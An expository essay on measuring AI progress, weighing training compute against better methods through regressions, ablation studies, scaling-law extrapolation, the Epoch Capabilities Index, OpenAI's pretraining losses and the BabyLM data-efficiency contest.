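| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Model | −1.3 |

By this calculation, compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. The model effect is negative because Llama 2 was unusually efficient for a Meta model and GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model.

Compute still accounts for about half of the rise or more when two assumptions change. The estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5 is high for a model released in early 2025, because the largest training runs likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP that year. If OpenAI used a tenth of that estimate, compute would account for 84% of the rise, and GPT-4.5 would no longer look inefficient for an OpenAI model. If the slope is 0.47, as it is among larger models, compute accounts for 68%. With both changes, its share is about half.

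Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the 16 estimated models, and compute remained the largest source of progress at the frontier. This check offers limited reassurance because the best remaining model is DeepSeek-V3, and the study's figure for its compute is much higher than its active parameters imply. At the study's figure, scaling explains about 80% of the rise in log-odds from Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3. The active parameters imply only four times Llama 2's compute, which would explain about a quarter of the rise at the same slope. Re-estimating all the coefficients might change this share, but DeepSeek-V3 is a clear case of a large gain at the frontier with a modest increase in compute.

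GPT-4.5 reached the top mainly because OpenAI used far more compute to train it, while DeepSeek came within 12 points of it mostly by other means. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute. That is plausible for the very highest score, but the data suggest that a rival with much less compute could come close. Their data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, so they cannot show how much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning.

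### A controlled comparison of architectures

A regression has to compare models that differ in data, design and post-training at once, while an experiment can hold most of these fixed. One such experiment, from 2023, compared two designs for recognising images. A convolutional network, or ConvNet, slides small filters across a picture to detect local patterns. A Vision Transformer treats patches of the picture as tokens.

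By the early 2020s many researchers preferred Transformers. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes a "widely held belief" that they were more accurate, efficient and scalable. The paper introduced ConvNeXt, a ConvNet built from design choices that researchers had previously studied separately, and showed that it could compete with leading Vision Transformers on several benchmarks. Defenders of the Transformer could still argue that its advantage would appear with enough data.

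Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested that argument at Google DeepMind in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They trained NFNets, an existing family of ConvNets, on JFT-4B, a very large collection of labelled images. They made the networks deeper and wider as training compute grew from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU v4 chips. The loss on unseen images fell in a straight line against compute, with both on logarithmic scales, as a scaling law predicts. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the networks matched the published results of Vision Transformers with comparable compute. The best network classified 90.4% of the images correctly.

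An apparent advantage of the Transformer disappeared once the ConvNet had similar resources. ConvNets may have seemed weaker in the past because they were compared with less data or less compute. However, Smith and colleagues compared their networks with results that other teams had reported, so tuning and other details could still differ. The experiment also covers only one kind of task, and a Transformer that matches a ConvNet on photographs may still be the better choice for a system that must also handle text.

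Compute-matched comparisons since then have not always produced a tie, because equal compute removes an advantage only if a difference in resources caused it. In language modelling, Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain for the modern Transformer over the LSTM in 2025.

### Google's explanation for Gemini 4 Argon

Developers can explain their progress using information that outsiders lack, such as how much compute they used. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and that some parts of the research are becoming automated but humans remain involved. Argon had scored above the trend on Google's internal index of capability, which could have been a sign that AI was speeding up its own development. Google instead attributed the score to more compute and organisational investment, as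 Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

Google's explanation resembles the GPT-4.5 result, in that a record score came largely from greater resources. It is also Google's own account of its work, and Google has not published how much each of the two causes it names contributed. A month later, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, emphasized recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called it a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements may be true, since Google's October explanation was about one model's score and Kavukcuoglu was speaking about the lab's recent progress in general.

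They are also hard to separate in principle, because research itself uses compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, discusses a similar attribution by METR, which estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. He uses a model in which progress depends on both research labour, by people or AI, and compute for experiments:

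progress ∝ labour^0.55 · compute^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that more productive researchers give a company a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments, and that accounting for this lowers AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than 50%. The same could apply to Google, which may have added some of its extra compute because AI tools gave its researchers more ideas worth testing.

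## Why an efficiency advantage depends on scale and on the baseline

A claim that a method is ten times as efficient is incomplete without the compute level and the method it was compared with. The advantage can grow, shrink or reverse as training runs get larger, and it can be huge against an old method but negligible against a recent one. For example, Mertens and colleagues' ranking of developers changed sharply when they restricted the sample to larger models. Every estimate of how fast AI methods are improving also depends on scale and baseline.

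### Two scaling curves that cross

Researchers call the part of the loss above a scaling law's floor the reducible loss. Suppose it depends on compute as follows for two methods:

A: 1.0 · c^(−0.10)

B: 1.2 · c^(−0.15)

Here c is training compute as a multiple of a reference amount. B has the higher loss at c = 1, but its larger exponent makes its loss fall faster. The curves meet where c^0.05 = 1.2, at c = 1.2²⁰, or about 38. A has the lower loss below that level, and B has the lower loss above it.

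| Compute (c) | Loss of A | Loss of B | B's gain, if A must match B | B's gain, if B must match A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 38 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 16 | 6.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 160 | 30 |

The last two columns give B's compute-equivalent gain, calculated in two ways. At c = 10,000, A would need 16 times as much compute to match B's result, but B could match A's result with 1/6.4 of the compute. The formal definition by Gundlach and colleagues starts from the old method's compute, so it corresponds to the last column.

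If both methods had the same exponent, the efficiency gain would be scale-invariant, meaning the same at every level of compute. For example, a method with a reducible loss of 0.9 · c^(−0.10) would always be 2.9 times as efficient as A. A small experiment is enough to measure such a gain. But a team that tested B only at c = 1 would discard a method that clearly outperforms A at c = 10,000. Gundlach and colleagues therefore suspect that a shortage of compute can keep researchers from discovering better methods, as well as from using them.

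Small errors in an exponent also cause large errors when the curves are extrapolated far. If B's exponent were 0.14 instead of 0.15, the curves would cross at c = 95 instead of 38, and the gain at c = 10,000 would fall from 16 to about 6.

### From 44-fold to 22,000-fold

In an early estimate, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Because the target stayed at AlexNet's level, the result describes progress at the low end of the performance that developers cared about in 2019.

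*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. That is 2.5-fold a year over 11 years, slightly less than the 2.8-fold implied by the study's eight-month halving time. Because the estimate treats efficiency as a function of the date, it cannot show whether someone training a small model in 2023 benefited as much as someone training a large one.

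Historical data also have a selection problem. If developers with better methods tend to train larger models, a regression can easily attribute to compute the gains that came from methods, or the reverse. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could lower the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. That would leave a gain of roughly 2,000-fold.

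### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a system and measure how much worse the system performs. They started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time, and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3 on unseen web text.

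| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Rescaling values before each block of the network | Rescaling after each block | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD, a simpler optimiser | 1.67 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05 |

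Multiplying the gains from individual changes overestimates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro" Transformer with an older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the individual gains implied that the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but the measured gain was only 1.33. With the change from LSTM to Transformer included, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain 7.9. The measured figures come from curves fitted to many runs. Individual training curves give 2.7 and 5.9, which are still well below the products.

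They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts do not suit it. Replacing parts one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed. Every gain in the table uses the modern Transformer as its baseline, and the same change could have helped a researcher less in 2017.

Some improvements are hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took figures from other papers. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these give a total of about 76, which is still about 290 times smaller than the historical estimate.

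### LSTMs and Transformers at increasing scale

The missing gain could come from improvements that help larger models more. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a Transformer can relate each token directly to earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design at 11 sizes and fitted a power law to the best results above 10¹⁶ FLOP.

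| Design | Exponent | Fall in reducible loss per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14% |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 19% |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 19% |

In the experiment, the modern Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. The two Transformers had nearly the same exponent, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the changes since 2017 as scale-invariant.

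The comparison may underestimate the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and few have done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues made several choices in the LSTM's favour, such as using a single layer, which did better than two at every size they tried. They concede that better settings could still narrow the gap or even change the exponent. All the models also read text in stretches of 128 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about long documents.

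### The extrapolation behind the conclusion

The largest Transformer run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6·N·D formula. Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted curves to about 60,000 times that compute, or 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate an efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
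|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |

The second row refers to two recipes for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into model size. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow at about the same rate, a rule now named after their model, Chinchilla. Under a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, switching from the first recipe to the second makes almost no difference at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but yields a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² and a more than 40-fold gain at 10²⁵. The formula assumes that developers made this switch, but for many models only the developers know whether they did.

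The experiments show that the Transformer's advantage grows across a limited range of small models. The 3,360-fold figure depends on the trend continuing far beyond that range. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction. When they kept the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where they had data, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The true gain could therefore be well below the historical estimate of 22,000-fold, or above it. The two architectural and scaling changes still accounted for most of the gain in every version, so that finding is better supported than the total.

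The total also depends on which method's compute is fixed, as in the example of A and B. According to the published fits, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute to match a Retro Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is close to the 1,300-fold gain from the first two rows of the table. But to match an LSTM trained with that much compute, the Transformer would need about 1/230 as much. The paper's formal definition gives the 230-fold figure, but its headline result is based on the larger one.

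Gundlach and colleagues estimate that total progress from better methods is only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP. They compare this with a 32-fold improvement in hardware over ten years under Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. A developer with little compute may therefore have gained more from better chips than from better methods.

The choice of baseline can even determine whether efficiency appears to improve at all. If a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer every year without changing the design, its efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, because the curves diverge as scale increases. Its gain over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold. Using the 63% figure to forecast future discoveries would mean counting the 2017 invention of the Transformer again each year.

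### Data may matter less as models grow

Gundlach and colleagues did not test training data, which may be the largest source of recent gains in small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one public model recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses are not comparable when the training data differ, so they compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved scores as much as using 12 times the compute, and better model recipes as much as using 3.7 times.

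The model and data improvements hardly interacted, unlike the components of a Transformer. Adding a model effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the two factors multiply, the total improvement is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less in larger models, which have more capacity to spare for bad text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same text many times. If they are right, the gain from better data shrinks with scale while the gain from the Transformer grows, so a small experiment overestimates the first gain at large scale and underestimates the second.

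They also think that compute efficiency undervalues much of the research on models. Many changes to architecture and software mainly keep training from failing on very large clusters. At 10¹⁹ FLOP the older recipes still work, so such a change may appear worth little.

### Optimisers

Gundlach and colleagues found that AdamW's advantage over SGD hardly changed with scale, but *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that newer optimisers' gains over AdamW shrink as models grow. Wen and colleagues tuned ten optimisers separately on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The fastest, including Muon and SOAP, multiply each update by a matrix instead of scaling each parameter individually. Their speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4 times on the smallest models to 1.1 times on the largest. Earlier papers had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times,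 partly because they compared new optimisers with a poorly tuned AdamW.

The two results are compatible because they use different baselines and model sizes. Gundlach and colleagues compared AdamW with an older optimiser, SGD, in models with at most 29 million parameters. Wen and colleagues compared newer optimisers with AdamW in models at least several times larger. SGD was also unstable in the first study, and the team found it nearly impossible to scale with batches of more than 128 examples, so the comparison with SGD is a weak basis for a general rule about optimisers.

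A tiny difference in exponents is also enough to make a speedup shrink. Going from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters with proportionally more data takes roughly 100 times the compute. By a rough conversion, exponents of 0.093 and 0.088 would turn a 1.4-fold gain into a 1.1-fold gain over that range. The exponents for the modern and Retro Transformers differ by nearly as much, at 0.093 and 0.089. If that difference is real, the gain that Gundlach and colleagues treat as constant would almost double between 10¹⁶ and 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

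### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Loss is unsuitable for comparing the finished models of different developers, and individual benchmarks soon become too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which models a score as:

score = σ(slope · (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is the S-curve that turns log-odds back into a percentage. Each model has a single capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 (capability 1.60) would score 31% and GPT-5 (capability 2.65) would score 79%.

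A computer searches for the values that best fit all 1,324 known scores at once, which come from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models need not have taken the same benchmark, as long as other models link their benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index uses the same method with a different scale.

The fit uses no information about compute, so the researchers could add it afterwards:

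capability = k · ln(compute) + b

A better method raises b. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which includes several sizes trained with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

That estimate could be far off, because it depends on few models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold yearly reduction, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20-fold. Estimates range from 1-fold to 50-fold. Estimating k from all the models with known compute gives 2.7-fold, but later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, which makes compute look more valuable than it is. Ho and colleagues also assume that efficiency gains are the same at every scale. They had too little data to test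 whether the advantage grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

The index has also risen faster since reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has grown nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. The index alone does not show that better methods caused this, since developers may also have used more compute to train models or to generate answers. A version of the statistical test for acceleration also gave false positives 38% of the time on average in simulations without any acceleration.

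### How fast followers catch up

Estimated rates of efficiency improvement are much higher when they measure how quickly anyone can match an existing model with less training compute. This catch-up rate indicates how soon smaller developers can afford a capability. Frontier progress is how much more capable the best models would become if their compute stayed the same. Catching up can be faster because a follower knows that the goal is reachable, may know roughly how the leader got there, and can train on a stronger model's outputs.

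Ho and colleagues estimated catch-up by grouping models of similar capability and tracking the least compute any model in each group needed. The median reduction was about tenfold a year, but results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold. A similar calculation for models from 2023 to 2025, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold. Results at individual capability levels range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold.

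These rates depend heavily on the starting model. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that gain every month for a year would multiply efficiency by 5¹², or more than 200 million. Grok 4 used a lot of training compute for its capability, so most of the fivefold difference probably existed before either model came out.

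Later models may also have had more training on material that resembles the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some compute from training to use. The evidence still supports a catch-up rate well above threefold a year for benchmark scores, but 60-fold a year would be a poor estimate of how fast the frontier would advance with constant compute.

### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses, which gave outsiders a longer record from a single developer. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left out an internal OpenAI model and fitted two straight lines to the other figures, one before February 2026 and one after. The loss fell by 0.022 a year on the first line and by 0.156 a year on the second.

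Equal drops in loss represent different gains in efficiency, because each drop takes more compute as the loss approaches its floor. With an exponent of 0.10, lowering the reducible loss from 0.5 to 0.4 takes about 9 times the compute, while lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 takes about 58 times. A faster fall near the floor is therefore more impressive than it looks on OpenAI's chart, but analysts cannot convert it into an efficiency gain without the training compute, which the chart omits. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-4.5 and the later GPT-5.5 have similar losses. If OpenAI published the compute behind both, analysts could directly compare how much each model needed to reach about the same loss.

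In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw offers an ordinary explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied two years of research at once in a model code-named Spud, around March 2026. The company could follow it with larger runs on hardware it had already accumulated. gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation until a better one appears.

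If gw is right, the sevenfold ratio compares a burst of delayed progress with an unusually slow period. Over the whole period from late 2022 to late 2026, the fitted lines fall by about 0.05 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate, which would still be an acceleration but a much smaller one.

Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the published losses are per-token averages that weren't corrected for this change, longer tokens would have raised them and hidden some early progress. This would make the curve look too flat before 2026, but it would not explain the steep fall afterwards.

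Anthropic responded in December with a loss curve of its own. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), lead author of the 2020 scaling recipe and now Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning. That omission can be large. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

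On Ho and colleagues' original scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and o3 at its high setting 2.51. With the average Llama slope, that difference corresponds to about 80 times the training compute, and estimates from the three families range from 40 to almost 500 times. Gundlach and colleagues cite a much lower estimate by Ho and Berg, who equate the shift to reasoning models with a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Because o3 also uses more compute to answer each question, neither figure measures a gain in training efficiency alone.

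## Comparing systems by how much data they need

Pretraining compute is growing much faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of fourfold growth a year for compute and about 3% a year for web text. A developer who is running out of new text needs methods that learn more from the text already available. Sample efficiency measures how well a system performs for a given amount of training data or experience.

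Like efficiency in compute, sample efficiency is a curve. BabyLM, a yearly contest to train language models on roughly as many words as a child encounters, supplies two points on such a curve for two reference models. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report these average scores on language tasks:

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
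|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 57.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-2 | 49.1 | 55.4 |

In a fixed-budget comparison, GPT-BERT beats GPT-2 by 8.2 points with 10 million words of training data and by 7.3 with 100 million. In a fixed-target comparison, GPT-BERT needs less than a tenth of the data to match GPT-2, because it scores higher with 10 million words than GPT-2 does with 100 million. Its 10-million-word run also used less compute, about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP by the 6·N·D formula, or roughly a thirtieth of the 100-million-word GPT-2 run. The organisers describe GPT-2 as a naive baseline, so the saving over a well-tuned GPT-2 is probably smaller.

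Few comparisons of sample efficiency are this clear. Most hold the amount of data equal but let compute vary, so a team can win by using more compute.

The result can also depend on where training stops. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026), which describes a BabyLM entry, compares two ways to summarise a training run. A measure of tokens saved was highly sensitive to the chosen cutoff, while a ratio based on the area under the whole loss curve was more robust.

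### What counts as data

"Trained on 100 million words" can describe very different amounts of learning material. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules of the BabyLM contest, which treat four quantities differently. The last column gives the limits for Strict, the larger English track.

| Quantity | Meaning | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
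| Unique data | Words in the training corpus | At most 100 million |
| Exposure | Words the model reads, counting repeats | At most 1 billion |
| Generated data | Text that another model writes for training | Counts as training text |
| Data absorbed in pretraining | Text from which that other model learned | Usually does not count |

An epoch is one pass through the whole corpus, so these limits allow about ten epochs. The corresponding limits for the smaller track, Strict-Small, are 10 million and 100 million words. The organisers count words separated by spaces. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a report on a Strict-Small entry, notes that token counts cannot replace word counts because one word can produce several tokens.

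The last row of the table leaves a large gap. Entrants may use a helper model from an approved list to write training text or grade their own model's output, in imitation of a parent or teacher. The helper may have learned from trillions of words, but those words count only if entrants use distillation in the strict sense, where their model learns from the helper's probabilities for each possible token. Probabilities carry more information per token than plain text, which is a reason to treat them more strictly. But text from a well-trained model also contains knowledge that the model gained from its training data.

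The limits also exclude some data used in testing. For GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the organisers let each model train on extra labelled examples, because models this small otherwise scored about as well as random guessing. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) accept this in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* because training on one task adds little to a model's general command of language. Every entrant receives the same examples, so the ranking remains fair, but a GLUE score does not show what a model learned from 100 million words alone.

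### BabyLM before the limit on exposure

The contest began in 2023, prompted by how few words children need to learn a language. They hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to Hu and colleagues, and by then they have mastered their native language. Olmo 3's main pretraining stage used about 40,000 times that number. The organisers limited unique data to 100 million or 10 million words and let entrants train on it as often as they liked.

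The winner, ELC-BERT, trained on the larger corpus more than 450 times, or at least 45 billion words counting repeats, and on the smaller one more than 2,000 times, or at least 20 billion words. The organisers' account, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), reports that ELC-BERT trained on about as many samples as BERT, although its corpus was about 3% as large.

ELC-BERT's combined score of 0.74 was higher than the 0.71 of Llama 2 70B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens. This does not mean that ELC-BERT was the better language model, because most of its lead came from MSGS, a test of whether models generalise from grammar or from superficial features. ELC-BERT scored 0.47 on MSGS and Llama 2 scored 0.26. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, ELC-BERT led by only 0.85 to 0.84, and on GLUE it trailed by 0.78 to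 0.84.

Another 2023 entry, Contextualizer, showed that some ways of repeating the same text are more useful than others. It combined chunks of text from different contexts, 40 times for each chunk, to produce as many training samples as a corpus of 4 billion words. This worked better than reading the same samples 40 times. Both approaches used the same unique data and about the same amount of compute, so the new arrangements must have helped.

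#### The link between compute and score in 2024

After the first contest, the organisers suspected that compute explained much of the winners' success, and in 2024 they collected enough information to test this. Hu and colleagues regressed the entries' average text scores on the logarithm of training FLOP, the basic architecture and the track. Entries trained with more compute scored higher (coefficient 2.7, p < 0.01). A tenfold increase in compute was associated with 2.7 more points if the logarithm is base 10, or 6.2 more if it is natural. None of the architectures had a statistically significant effect.

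A second regression estimated the effect of each type of method. New training objectives were associated with 4.5 more points, new datasets with 4.8 and architectural changes with 3.5. But this regression did not include compute. If teams with new training objectives also trained for longer, the 4.5-point estimate would include some of the gain from longer training.

The 2024 winner was GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. It scored 75.7 in the 100-million-word track, 7.9 points more than the runner-up. With only 10 million words it scored 70.4, which would have beaten the runner-up in the larger track. Compute could explain part of this lead. To gain 7.9 points, a team would need about 19 times the compute if each tenfold increase adds 6.2 points, and more than 800 times if it adds 2.7.

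### What changed when exposure was capped

In 2025 the organisers introduced the limits of 100 million and 1 billion words of exposure because children do not hear everything hundreds of times, and because long training runs favour groups with more hardware.

Under the new rule, the organisers retrained GPT-BERT for ten epochs as a baseline, which partly tested whether its strength came from training for many epochs. In the 100-million-word track, its best version scored 63.0 on the language tasks and the best new entry scored 58.4, so many epochs were not the only reason for its strength. In the 10-million-word track, a new entry called AMLM narrowly beat it, 58.3 to 57.3. AMLM changes which words it hides during training according to how well the model already predicts them.

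Charpentier and colleagues no longer found a strong relationship between training FLOP and score in either main text track. They found a positive correlation only in the interaction track, in which models learned from a teacher's feedback. They conclude that some approaches can outperform others for reasons other than compute.

That conclusion is plausible, but the lack of a correlation is weak evidence for it. The 2025 contest had half as many models as the 2024 contest, and the average score now included measures of how closely a model resembles human readers and learners. Entrants also reported their own FLOP figures, and some of these cannot be right. The FLOP axis on the organisers' chart for the 10-million-word track extends down to about 10⁵, whereas the GPT-BERT baseline in that track took about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Someone may have entered a figure in the wrong unit, and such errors can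 hide a real correlation.

Limiting exposure also does not limit compute, because a larger model uses more operations per word. Choshen and colleagues considered limiting compute directly but decided against it. They doubt that BabyLM entries use more computation than a child's brain does, and they fear that having to count FLOP would discourage entrants. They acknowledge that rich teams can still run more experiments to find good settings.

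### New ways to spend compute in 2026

Teams can use extra compute without exceeding the limits by enlarging the model, but this works only up to a point. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained standard Transformers with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10 to 100 million words, always for ten epochs. Larger models kept reaching a lower loss on the training text, but on small corpora their test scores eventually levelled off or fell. This is overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training text that do not carry over to new text.

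The best model size depended on the test as well as the corpus. As models grew, scores on BLiMP, the grammar test, levelled off fairly early, while scores on COMPS, which tests knowledge of the properties of things, kept rising with corpora of 50 and 100 million words. Gülbahar and colleagues suggest that extra parameters help a model memorise facts after they have stopped improving its grammar.

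RecursiveGPT reuses one block of the network many times, much like the Universal Transformer, so it can use more compute on each word with less risk of overfitting. When trained on about 10 million words, a version with 27.6 million parameters achieved its best average score over three tests, 46.2, with 16 repetitions, compared with 45.1 for the best standard model. Scores declined slightly with more than 16 repetitions, possibly because the network became harder to train.

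Trained on 100 million words, a recursive model with 404 million parameters beat a standard one with 1.22 billion, but it used substantially more compute. Gülbahar and colleagues wanted to turn compute into better results when more data is unavailable, and they say that compute efficiency was not their goal. Their model improved sample efficiency, though a developer with plenty of text might prefer the standard model.

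Repetition can also save memory. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a model with 12.2 million parameters that scored 48.5 on the language tasks of the 2026 Strict-Small leaderboard in July. The official GPT-2 baseline, with 124 million parameters, scored 49.0. The two models perform almost equally when compared at equal data, but a comparison at equal parameters would strongly favour the looped model.

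#### An entry that borrowed from a larger model

The new multilingual track covers English, Dutch and Chinese. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes the entry that ranked first in this track when submitted. Edman and Fraser used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a pretrained Chinese model, to shorten the English text and then translate it into the other two languages. Removing filler words and repetition cut the text to less than a third of its length, so more content fitted into the same number of words.

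| Version of the entry | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 39.5 |
| With short examples joined into longer passages | 45.8 |
| With text shortened and translated by Qwen2.5 | 48.5 |
| With a model about four times as large | 49.3 |
| With characters instead of larger tokens | 50.2 |

Joining short examples into longer passages, which requires no other model, accounts for 6.3 of the 10.7 points of improvement. Text from Qwen2.5, which was trained on an enormous corpus, added 2.7. That part of the gain depends on data outside the 100-million-word limit, so it shows how to use an existing model well but gives little evidence about learning a language from scratch.

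The last two steps added 1.7 points and required more compute. Reading characters makes the text several times longer for the model, although the word count stays the same. The larger model also needed protection from overfitting. When Edman and Fraser fine-tuned all its parameters, its average fell to 36.2, compared with 49.3 when they trained only a small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA.

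The organisers hold back some tasks until shortly before the deadline, to check whether entrants have tailored their models to the known tasks. Qwenfant's lead over the official baseline was 11 points without the hidden tasks and 6.5 with them. Its smaller version, with 0.1 billion parameters, led by 5.0, so most of the advantage did not require a larger model.

### Pretraining with unlimited compute

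Kim and colleagues removed the compute limit but limited the data to 200 million tokens of web text. They asked how low the loss could go if a developer could repeat the text, enlarge the model and train any number of models.

They began with standard practice. Training for too many epochs raised the loss on unseen text, and so did using too many parameters. Even after tuning, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss that standard practice could reach was 3.75.

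The remedy for overfitting was much stronger weight decay, the setting that keeps parameters small. Developers commonly set it to 0.1, a value inherited from earlier models. Kim and colleagues found that the best value was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2 for the two largest models, about 30 times the usual value. With learning rate and epochs tuned as well, the loss fell steadily with model size and fitted this formula, where N is the number of parameters in billions:

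loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

The floor of this scaling law, which Kim and colleagues call the asymptote, is 3.43. They propose comparing methods by their asymptotes, because any fixed model size would be an arbitrary choice when compute is unlimited.

#### Why several models beat one large one

An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose predictions are combined. Kim and colleagues trained models on the same text with different random starting points and text orders, then averaged their outputs before converting them into probabilities. As more models of 300 million parameters each are added, the ensemble's estimated loss approaches 3.34. An ensemble of three has a loss below 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size.

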